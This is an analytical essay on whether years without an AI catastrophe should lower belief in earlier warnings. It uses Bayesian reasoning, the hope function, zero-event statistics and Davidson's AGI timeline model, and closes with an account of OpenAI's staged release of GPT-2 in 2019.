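# Whether years without AI catastrophe discredit earlier warnings

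## The argument from uneventful years

For more than a decade, philosophers and computer scientists, and lately the heads of AI companies, have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning anything from mass death to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. No catastrophe has happened, and critics often treat this as a test that the warnings failed. They often cite two episodes. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published it that November after, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, "the feared harms never materialized". In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the laboratories carried on.

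About two years after the letter, David Shapiro made the argument in one sentence: "Not only did the Pause fail to happen, but nothing bad happened either." Shapiro, a YouTube commentator who joined the AI safety movement before ChatGPT appeared and later left it, was writing as daveshap in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*.

### Premises and conclusion

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

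1. Someone warned that AI might cause a certain harm.
2. Time passed.
3. The harm did not come.
4. So the warning was wrong.

A warning here is any public claim that AI may cause a stated harm, whether or not it gives a date, a condition or a probability. An uneventful year is one without a catastrophe, even if smaller harms occurred. By that definition, 2026 has been uneventful so far, although AI systems did limited damage in several incidents.

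Step 4 follows from the first three steps only with a further premise, which people who use the argument seldom state, that the harm would have come by now if the warning had been right. With that premise the argument is valid, but whether the premise is true depends on the warning. In 2026, it is true of "this will happen before 2025" but false of "this may happen before 2100". Shapiro's line works only if the people who wanted a pause expected something terrible within two years of a refusal.

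### Three conclusions from one record

Critics draw three conclusions from the uneventful years: the risk is lower than the warnings claimed, the people who gave the warnings are unreliable, and warnings of this kind always turn out to be wrong. A critic can accept any one of these and reject the others, and several do.

Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, declared on X on August 9, 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomer" is the critics' nickname for people who fear an AI catastrophe.) Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. Sacks wrote that the narratives were based on a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a technology that can do whatever people can do, in which the leading model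 would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Instead, he saw five American companies whose models scored about the same, overtook one another with each release and grew more specialized.

Sacks therefore argued from the absence of a step expected to precede disaster, whereas Shapiro had argued from the absence of disaster itself. Sacks's argument is better because it specifies what observers should have seen by then if the story were true, but it also applies to fewer fears. Competition among five companies bears on the fear that one system will outrun all others, and has much less to do with the fear that somebody will use a widely available model to make a pathogen. Sacks also acknowledged that "this could change". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Krishnan calling the notion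 of imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong", but he did not say how many years "imminent" covered. The background to both statements was OpenAI's release that month of GPT-5, which disappointed many users.

El Louadi (2025) makes a related academic argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He compared each step in the reasoning of two works from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the record of 2023 to 2025, and concluded that the existential-risk thesis remained "a speculative hypothesis". Both works were less than a year old when he wrote, so there had been little time for events to contradict them. He examined whether their premises had support at the outset, which is a fair question, but years without catastrophe do little to answer it.

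Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*, criticized the forecasters themselves in harsher terms on March 2, 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He wrote that the doomer community's forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong", because "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize". Mock cites no particular forecast or date to support this claim. In the extract in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), he argues that the forecasters assume people in power will act on clear and predictable interests, and so cannot foresee impulsive or spiteful actions.

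The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted Mock with approval that month. Marcus had signed the 2023 letter himself, so he is hard to cite in support of dismissing the danger. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he criticizes those who said that general AI was near. In his view, they advertised the products of the companies they hoped to slow, and they may leave the public unwilling to listen "when true AGI does arrive". He wants more work on safety and says that even ten or twenty years would not be long. Marcus faults these forecasters for overestimating the technology, and the absence of a catastrophe plays little part in his criticism.

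Ioan Marc Jones wrote *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for the campaign group Pull the Plug on October 28, 2026, after a new round of extinction warnings by Anthropic staff. He lists earlier alarms about lost jobs, imminent "unimaginable risks" and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass." The harms he lists differ widely in size and expected timing. For the imminent risks, he links to a May 2023 news report on a statement by AI leaders about extinction, but that statement gave no date. He too stops short of calling the danger unreal. He describes the existential threat as "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and objects that exaggeration makes people stop listening.

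Some critics acknowledge what the forecasters got right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates two predictions that the same circles made: that AI would improve very fast, and that it would transform the world. He grants that the people who made the first prediction "have clearly been correct" but asks where the second prediction's growth and job losses are. Anyone who judges the forecasters by results has to count their correct predictions as well as their wrong ones.

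The broadest version of the argument applies to every prediction of technological doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and notes that civilization is still standing. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, groups AI warnings with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* recalls the panics over self-replicating nanomachines and genetically modified food and concludes, "We're still here." The Dossier's partisan piece *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* charges that the catastrophe "keeps failing to arrive on schedule". However, its first AI example is an October 2025 Senate committee report about jobs that could disappear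 within a decade, a period that ends in 2035.

Two of these writers qualify the point. Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately, and TechCentral.ie concedes that it is new for a technology's builders to raise the alarm. Recht has a weightier complaint that does not depend on how many years pass without catastrophe. He thinks that AI forecasts record what the companies want to build, which makes them "design documents, not forecasts", and this complaint would stand even if every forecast came true.

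Much skepticism about AI catastrophe doesn't rely on the argument from uneventful years. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects to how the debate is framed and to journalists' deference to industry insiders. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that forecasts vary so widely. One group of nine forecasters in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a study with 89 participants put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. To Véliz, predictions so far apart are "not saying much about the world". Whether or not these objections are right, another year without catastrophe would not strengthen either of them.

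### The defenders' reply

People who stand by the warnings answer that most of them either had long horizons or concerned systems that nobody has built yet. The journalist behind Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, for a feature in *MIT Technology Review* that followed the GPT-5 disappointment. They commonly expect the danger to come after AGI exists, so years without AGI don't test that expectation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told him that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify a large effort now. The three years since 2023 make up less than 2% of the period covered by the 30.5% forecast. This reply doesn't defend warnings that gave a near date, however. Most of the interviewees also said that their estimates of when dangerous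 systems would arrive had moved slightly later over the previous year, so they did treat that year's events as evidence.

### The five parts of a warning

Whether the critics or the defenders are right about a given warning depends on its terms. A complete warning has five parts: the harm, the system that would cause it, the horizon (the period within which the harm may occur), any condition on which it depends, and a probability.

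A storm forecast has the same parts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a storm gathering offshore will tear roofs off a coastal town by Sunday night if it holds its course. A blue sky on Friday is little evidence either way, because the forecast's horizon is still open. A harmless shower on Thursday is no evidence about the storm, because it is a different weather system. If the storm turns out to sea, the condition has failed and the forecast no longer applies. The forecast is a false alarm, a warning whose horizon has closed without the harm, only if the storm holds its course and the roofs are intact on Monday. Even then, the forecaster had allowed a 70% chance of that outcome, so one false alarm is weak evidence of a bad forecaster. Twenty in a row would be strong evidence.

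Two warnings from autumn 2026 show how much real cases vary. Wennerberg (2026) quotes both in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (research on making AI systems act as their makers intend) at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance "is >10% within the next decade". Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, saw a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment, the failure of that effort, would end normal life for his readers within a year.

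| Part | Storm forecast | Hubinger, September 2026 | Shlegeris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Roofs torn off | Death of all humans | Death, enslavement, or collateral damage such as released bioweapons or major wars |
| System | The storm offshore | AI, of no stated kind | Misaligned AI |
| Horizon | Sunday night | About September 2036 | About November 2027 |
| Condition | The storm holds its course | None stated | None stated |
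| Probability | 30% | More than 10% | Maybe 20% |

A forecast's time frame is easily lost when people repeat it. The Irish Times reported a more than 10% chance that all humans would die by 2030 and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. This seems to combine two statements. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had posted, according to Prospect, that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The number came from Hubinger, whose ten-year forecast ends in 2036. Anyone who relies on the combined version could declare a false alarm about six years too soon.

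Warnings also lose their conditions when people restate them. A conditional warning applies only once a certain kind of system exists or somebody takes a certain step. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, states a condition but no date, so a year in which nobody builds a superintelligence does not test it. El Louadi nevertheless attributes a claim about the next decade to the book, along with *AI 2027*.

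Critics can legitimately complain that some warnings cannot be proved wrong. A warning with no time frame can never become a false alarm, and a warning that something "could" happen, with no probability, is consistent with any outcome. Coxon's post gives a time frame but no probability, so if 2031 arrives uneventfully, he can say that he was never wrong. People who issue such warnings can claim no credit for not being refuted, because no outcome could have refuted them.

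Giving a probability makes a warning testable, though a single outcome seldom settles whether it was right. If the chance of extinction within a decade were exactly 10%, humanity would survive the decade nine times in ten, so its survival to September 2036 would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's warning. Shlegeris gave a higher probability and a much shorter horizon, and his warning can be tested in November 2027.

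## How much an uneventful year should lower a probability

An uneventful year may lower a warning's credibility a lot, a little or not at all, depending on what the warning claimed. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let W be the hypothesis that a warning has the risk right, and let R be a rival hypothesis, such as the view that there is no risk. Let U be the observation that a certain period was uneventful, and write P(W|U) for the probability of W given U. Bayes' rule gives one equation for each hypothesis:

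P(W|U) = P(U|W) × P(W) ÷ P(U)

P(R|U) = P(U|R) × P(R) ÷ P(U)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(U), the overall probability of an uneventful period, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(W|U) ÷ P(R|U) = [P(W) ÷ P(R)] × [P(U|W) ÷ P(U|R)]

The odds that the warning is correct after the period equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the warning is correct, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

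Suppose that Shlegeris's year passes uneventfully. The chance of that was 80% if his 20% estimate was right and 100% if there was no risk, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. A reader who began by giving the two views equal odds should now give his estimate a 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, probability of being right. For Hubinger's warning, read as exactly 10%, that probability would fall from 50% to 47%, and only after the whole decade had passed uneventfully.

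An uneventful period counts against a warning only if harm in that period was more probable under the warning than under the rival forecast, which makes the likelihood ratio less than 1. If harm was equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the period favors neither. An uneventful period can also support a warning. If no disaster happens by 2025, a warning that the danger would begin in 2035 becomes more credible relative to a forecast of disaster by 2025.

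In *Absence of Evidence*, Allen Downey, who writes statistics textbooks, defines an observation as evidence against a hypothesis if it is less likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. By that definition, he argues, absence of evidence is very often evidence of absence. El Louadi applies the same idea when he writes that the absence of any observed strategic misalignment, or of a machine that kept improving itself, "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". If a near-term catastrophe would have required those signs by November 2025, when he wrote, he is right that its probability should fall. However, he doesn't estimate how likely the signs were under either hypothesis, so readers cannot tell how far it should fall.

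*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite claim, that uneventful years carry almost no information. It argues that theories predicting doom and theories predicting safety both fit the history of AI so far, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 and people keep the opinion they started with. A commenter objected that evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics is plentiful and that both camps argue from it. The author replied that more data help only where the rival theories predicted different data, and suggested that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs. That is correct, but whether two theories made different predictions about a given year depends on the theories. Shlegeris and a critic who sees no risk disagree about the year to November 2027, and the likelihood ratio between their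 views is 0.8 if that year is uneventful.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Anyone who would count a catastrophe as confirmation of a warning has to count its absence as some disconfirmation. Yudkowsky, whose own warnings are among the gravest, gave this rule the name "conservation of expected evidence". As Read the Sequences' *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states it, the probability that a person expects to hold after seeing the evidence must equal the probability that the person holds now. With C for a catastrophe in the period and U for its absence:

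P(W) = P(W|C) × P(C) + P(W|U) × P(U)

The present probability is thus an average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one is higher than the present probability, the other must be lower.

A reader might think a warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe this year is as likely to be right as the view that there is no chance at all. The reader's overall probability of a catastrophe is then 5%. A catastrophe would raise belief in the warning from 50% to 100%, while an uneventful year would lower it to 47.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average 50% (5% of 100 plus 95% of 47.4), as the rule requires. Critics may find it unfair that one disaster would settle the matter while an uneventful year lowers belief by less than three points, but the rule allows this. The fall is small because the reader already thought an uneventful year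 very likely. For the same reason, a critic who is 99% sure that next year will be uneventful will learn very little if it is.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their judges. The judges took both fear and calm in the accused as proof of guilt. A person who took every AI accident as a sign of coming disaster, and every quiet stretch as a sign that AI systems were waiting to act, would be reasoning the same way.

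The rule also limits the credit people can claim for warnings about the distant future. If someone says that all the danger lies after 2035, an uneventful 2027 is not evidence against the warning. But that person cannot claim to have been right if a catastrophe comes in 2027, because they assigned that year no more risk than a critic would have.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the principle to people who share his worries. Writing before GPT-5 existed, he argued that its release probably shouldn't raise anyone's probability of doom by much, since people could already foresee that AI would get a lot better. Today's estimate should already account for progress that everybody expects. If AI improves about as much as both sides expected in a given year, and no catastrophe occurs, the estimate should fall slightly or stay the same.

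### A constant hazard

The hazard rate, h, is the probability that the harm occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. The simplest assumption is that h stays the same from year to year, so the chance of n uneventful years in a row is (1 − h)^n. This is also the likelihood ratio when this hypothesis is compared with the view that there is no risk. For a reader who starts at even odds between the two, the results are as follows.

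| Hazard rate | Belief after 1 uneventful year | After 3 | After 7 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 49% | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| 10% a year | 47% | 42% | 32% | 11% |
| 50% a year | 33% | 11% | 0.8% | About 1 in a million |

Three full years have passed since the pause letter and seven since OpenAI published GPT-2. Seven uneventful years all but rule out a hazard of 50% a year and are substantial evidence against one of 10%. They are barely evidence against a hazard of 2%, although a constant 2% a year would be extremely serious, with an 18% chance of catastrophe in ten years and 64% in fifty. It would take 21 uneventful years to lower belief in the 10% hazard from 50% to 10%, and 109 years to do the same for the 2% hazard.

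A long record without catastrophe is strong evidence against a high yearly risk, because the yearly likelihood ratios multiply. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two views of twenty dangerous years that all ended without catastrophe. The chance of such a record is about one in a million if the risk was 50% each year and 36% if it was 5%, so the record is about 375,000 times as likely if the risk was 5%.

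In most disputes about AI, the estimates are closer together than that. If someone starts out thinking that annual risks of 2% and 1% are equally likely to be correct, seven uneventful years lower the probability of the 2% figure only from 50% to 48%.

The result also depends on the starting probability, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply. Suppose a worried reader is 90% confident that the yearly hazard is 10%, a critic is 1% confident of this, and both assign the remaining probability to there being no risk. After three uneventful years, the worried reader should be at 87% and the critic at 0.7%. Both have correctly multiplied their odds by 0.729, yet they disagree almost as much as before.

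### Three warnings after three uneventful years

How much a warning loses depends on how much of its probability fell in the years that have passed. The following three warnings might all sound equally alarming in a headline:

- "90% within three years"
- "10% within thirty years, spread evenly"
- "10%, all of it after year ten"

The period covered by the 90% warning has ended after three uneventful years. This outcome had a 10% chance if the forecaster was right about the odds, and a 99% chance if a rival who said 1% was right. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about one tenth, so belief in the forecaster falls from 50% to about 9%. A critic who cites the uneventful years therefore has strong evidence against this warning.

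The thirty-year warning predicted a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly at a third of a percentage point per year. Three years without a catastrophe eliminate one of those ten points, leaving nine out of 99, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9.1%. (The 9% in the previous case was the probability that a forecaster was right, down from 50%.) Someone who initially gave equal odds to this warning and a rival forecast of no risk would lower their belief in the warning from 50% to 49.7%.

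Three uneventful years do not lower the probability of the delayed warning at all, because the forecaster and the critics both assigned those years no risk. This holds only if the forecaster stated the delay beforehand. If a forecaster moves the start of the danger back by a year whenever a year ends quietly, each new date is a separate warning, and a reader can fairly count the earlier ones as failures.

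Shapiro's observation that nothing bad happened after the labs ignored the pause letter would therefore be nearly decisive against one of these warnings and almost irrelevant to the other two.

### The hope function

Under the thirty-year warning, each uneventful year lowers the total chance of catastrophe but raises the chance for the next year, which many people find hard to accept. At the start, the total is 10% and the chance for the first year is 0.333%. After three uneventful years, the total is 9.1% and the chance for the fourth year is 0.337%.

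In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), the psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold studied this pattern through everyday searches. In their main example, an assistant puts a letter in one of a desk's eight drawers 80% of the time and leaves it somewhere else 20% of the time. Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the fifth drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven empty drawers, only one drawer is left, so both chances are 33%.

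In general, if the total chance at the start is L, spread evenly over n places, and a search of i places has found nothing, then:

Total chance remaining = L × (n − i) ÷ (n − i × L)

Chance for the next place = L ÷ (n − i × L)

Counting gives the same answer as algebra. An 80% chance that something is in one of eight drawers is the same as certainty that it is in one of ten, two of which are locked. Each drawer found empty leaves fewer places it could be, so each remaining drawer becomes more likely to hold it, while the locked drawers make up a growing share of those left. The thirty-year warning corresponds to 300 equally likely slots, of which 30 are the coming years and 270 stand for no catastrophe within those years. After three uneventful years, 297 slots remain and 27 of them are years. The chance of catastrophe in the remaining years is then 27 ÷ 297, and the chance for each year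 is 1 ÷ 297.

| Uneventful years so far | Chance of catastrophe in the rest of the thirty years | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.333% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 0.337% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 0.345% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 0.357% |
| 29 | 0.37% | 0.369% |

The hope function also applies to things people fear. Falk and colleagues borrow a scene from a Graham Greene novel in which six guests each pull a Christmas cracker from a barrel. Their host claims that one of the six contains a bomb. Suppose there is a 50% chance he is lying. Each harmless cracker lowers the chance that there is a bomb but raises the chance that the next cracker explodes. After five, the chance that there is a bomb has fallen from 50% to 14%, and the chance that the next cracker explodes has risen from 8% to 14%.

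The rise depends on a closed list of places or a fixed horizon. Falk and colleagues also consider a drunk man who tries the keys on a ring in the dark, forgets which ones he has tried, and doesn't know whether he has the right ring. His chance of success on each attempt falls along with his confidence that he has the right ring, because a failed attempt doesn't eliminate any key. A constant hazard works the same way. If a reader initially thinks a 10% annual hazard and no risk are equally likely, the chance of catastrophe in the next year starts at 5% and falls to 4.2% after three uneventful years. So the feeling that a disaster is "overdue" has a basis only if the warning has a deadline, and in the thirty-year case the effect is tiny.

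Falk and colleagues tested how well people judge such cases by giving written problems to 61 people (36 psychology undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts and 25 high-school seniors). The problems came in eight versions, which differed in three ways. The story was about either the desk or a late-night bus that had a 60% chance of still running and, if running, was equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The question was about either the total chance or the chance for the next drawer or interval. People had to give either numbers or only the direction of change. Each person answered two problems that differed in all three ways.

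Of the 61 people, 35 saw that the total chance of the letter being in the desk falls with each empty drawer, 27 saw that the chance of it being in the next drawer rises, and only 12 got both directions right. Nobody gave a correct set of numbers. In about two thirds of the answers, people held constant something that should have changed. Some kept the total fixed, and one of them insisted, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points for every empty one, which leaves 40% after four drawers instead of the correct 67%.

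Both mistakes also appear in arguments about AI. A forecaster who still gives the thirty-year warning's 10% after twenty uneventful years, with the same end date and no new evidence, should now give 3.6%. Subtracting a fixed amount each year is a smaller mistake when the total is low. After three years, it gives 9.0% instead of the correct 9.1%.

In follow-up studies, the researchers drew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, which helped a good deal. In the first group of 54 people, a third solved the problem. Among 109 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 44% solved the version about the total and 67% solved the version about the next drawer. All 163 people then tried the bus problem, which has the same structure, and none solved it.

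The researchers suspect that statistics teaching is partly to blame. Students learn that past coin flips don't affect the next one, and they apply this lesson to cases where past failures are informative. The word problems in the study were about things the students wanted to find, and the researchers wondered whether people would judge a feared event differently. Still, so few students reasoned correctly about the eight drawers that public intuitions about what three quiet years mean for AI deserve little trust.

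### What a record of zero can rule out

A critic may prefer to set aside rival hypotheses and ask how high the risk could be, given the record alone. Doctors often face this question about a procedure that has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of a method that statisticians call the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ n, provided that n is above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore say that the risk of death is probably no higher than 3%.

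The limit is the highest risk at which a perfect record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. It is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of trials. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3 ÷ n. This approximation fails when there are few trials, and for three uneventful years it gives a limit of 100%.

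The exact upper bounds on a constant yearly hazard are 63% after three uneventful years and 35% after seven. Almost any warning fits under bounds this loose. Even "90% within three years", which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 54% a year, passes the test after three uneventful years, because it implies a 10% chance of such a run and the test rejects only forecasts that imply less than 5%. Hubinger's 10% in a decade comes to about 1% a year, which would take about 285 uneventful years to exclude.

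In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent explains how people misread such numbers. He examined arguments that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York could not destroy the Earth by creating a runaway form of matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and the Moon and the stars have survived them. One group of physicists calculated from the stars' survival that the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

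Kent points out that this is an upper bound, not an estimate. A larger risk would probably have left visible traces, but the true risk could be anything below the bound, including zero. The paper that derived the bound also called it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent replied that the bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. To decide whether a bound is reassuring by itself, he proposes asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

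By Kent's test, seven uneventful years offer no reassurance about AI, because nobody would accept a 35% yearly chance of catastrophe. They also give no reason to think the risk is anywhere near 35%. AI has no equivalent of the billions of years of natural collisions that the collider's defenders could cite. The calculation for AI also assumes that the risk is the same every year, and it ignores the selection bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to count the years.

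With so few trials, any estimate comes mostly from other knowledge. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on its risk, well above the older agent's known risk of 0.15%. When they assumed at the start that the new agent probably resembled the old one, the limit dropped to 0.11%. For ten patients without a reaction, the limit ranged from almost zero to 24% across several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral.

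Quigley, Revie and Dawson add in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that the rule of three gives a worst-case risk, while people usually want the most likely one. They suggest estimating the most likely risk as 2 ÷ (5n), where n is the number of harmless cases, which gives 0.8% after 50 cases. After seven uneventful years, the formula would give nearly 6% a year, a higher hazard than Hubinger's. Neither side should take that number seriously, because it comes almost entirely from the formula and hardly at all from the seven years.

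### Failed years in forecasts of general AI

Before GPT-2, forecasters had already asked what decades of failure to build general AI imply about when it will arrive. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) imagined that a weighted coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives. The 56 years without success since the 1956 Dartmouth conference would be almost impossible if the yearly chance were 90% and very unlikely if it were 10%, but unsurprising at either 1% or one in a million. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but very little evidence about whether to expect AI in 200 years or in two million.

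Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a fuller model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He treated each year since 1956 as a failed trial at developing AGI, with an unknown but constant chance of success. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. After the 64 failed years to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

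Davidson thought that this was far too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year and so implies a 91% chance within ten years. No sensible observer in 1956 should have believed that. He therefore let the user choose a starting chance of 1 ÷ N, and a number v for how firmly to hold it. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is:

1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

For a given v, the lower the first estimate, the less a run of failures should change it. With v set to 1, a traveler in an unfamiliar country who starts by giving rain a 1 in 2 chance each day should drop to 1 in 12 after ten dry days, while one who starts at 1 in 50 should drop only to 1 in 60. Someone who starts by giving AGI a 1 in 100 chance each year would, with the same v, drop to 1 in 150 after fifty years without it. With v at 0.1, they would drop to 1 in 600, which Davidson found much too large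 a change.

His preferred starting chance for AGI was 1 in 300 a year, which 64 years without AGI reduce to 1 in 364. He concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. After combining several versions of the model, he arrived at a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

Davidson used the formula to forecast a technology, but it also works for harm. Under it, uneventful years mostly lower the estimates of people who expected catastrophe almost at once. With v at 1, seven such years would reduce an initial yearly chance of 1 in 2 to 1 in 9, 1 in 10 to 1 in 17, and 1 in 100 to 1 in 107.

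Anyone using the model must also decide when to start counting. Davidson chose 1956 because failures before serious AI research began have little bearing on AI's prospects. Counting from 5000 BC would cut the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. He calls that figure misleading because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times. The same objection applies to critics who count all of civilization's survival as evidence about AI.

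A calendar year may be the wrong unit for counting trials. When Davidson counted growth in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow so fast that the near future would contain many more trials. He admits that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic and that his method leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to their goal. The assumption of a constant chance is even more doubtful for catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a permanent loss of human control, assumes that the hazard rises with the capability of the most advanced AI. If so, an uneventful year with GPT-2 was weaker evidence of safety than one with the systems of 2026.

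## GPT-2 in 2019: what OpenAI warned of and what happened

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue many kinds of opening with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was publishing only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

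### The warning in the original post

OpenAI could imagine people using such models to:

- write misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- mass-produce abusive or faked posts for social media
- mass-produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money

OpenAI feared that language models would make four kinds of misuse cheaper, all of which people already carried out without AI. Its post on GPT-2 contains no warning of mass death, extinction or loss of human control. Even if all four misuses had spread widely in 2019, the year would still have passed without a catastrophe, so the absence of one cannot show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2.

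The post clearly supplied only one of the five parts of a complete warning, the harm. It gave no date, condition or probability, and it was vague about the system, with some sentences about GPT-2 and others about "large language models" in general. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

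These are modest claims, but without a date they are also very hard to refute.

### How the phrase "too dangerous to release" spread

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines and does not appear in OpenAI's post. On the day of the announcement, Slashdot published *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019). The next day, The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which omitted the "may be".

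*Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to Futurism's *Amazing new AI churns out coherent paragraphs of text*. Yet David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, had told *Wired* only that "it could be" that someone malicious would be able to generate high-quality fake news. Other headlines went further, and the digital-rights group EFF noted one that read "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

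According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI said it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 to be dangerous. The lab said it just wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and that it worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

OpenAI was partly to blame for the headlines. It briefed selected journalists in advance and let some of them try the full model, while Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that no researchers he knew of had seen it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish* quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, telling reporters that the team had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily". By withholding the model for fear of misuse, OpenAI in effect judged it too dangerous to release for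 the time being. The phrase "too dangerous to release" is therefore a fair description of what OpenAI did, but it leaves out how unsure the lab was and how limited the feared harms were.

By November 2019, the security company Sophos was presenting the phrase as the creators' own initial judgment, in *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released*. In April 2026, The Decoder quoted it as something OpenAI had "declared". People who know the episode only from these retellings could easily think OpenAI had made a confident prediction that events had refuted.

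### Reactions in February 2019

Many AI researchers joked that they too had made an amazing breakthrough but that it was too dangerous to share at the moment, according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, pointed out on Twitter that every new human could also generate fake news and asked whether we should stop making babies, in a post he labeled as trolling.

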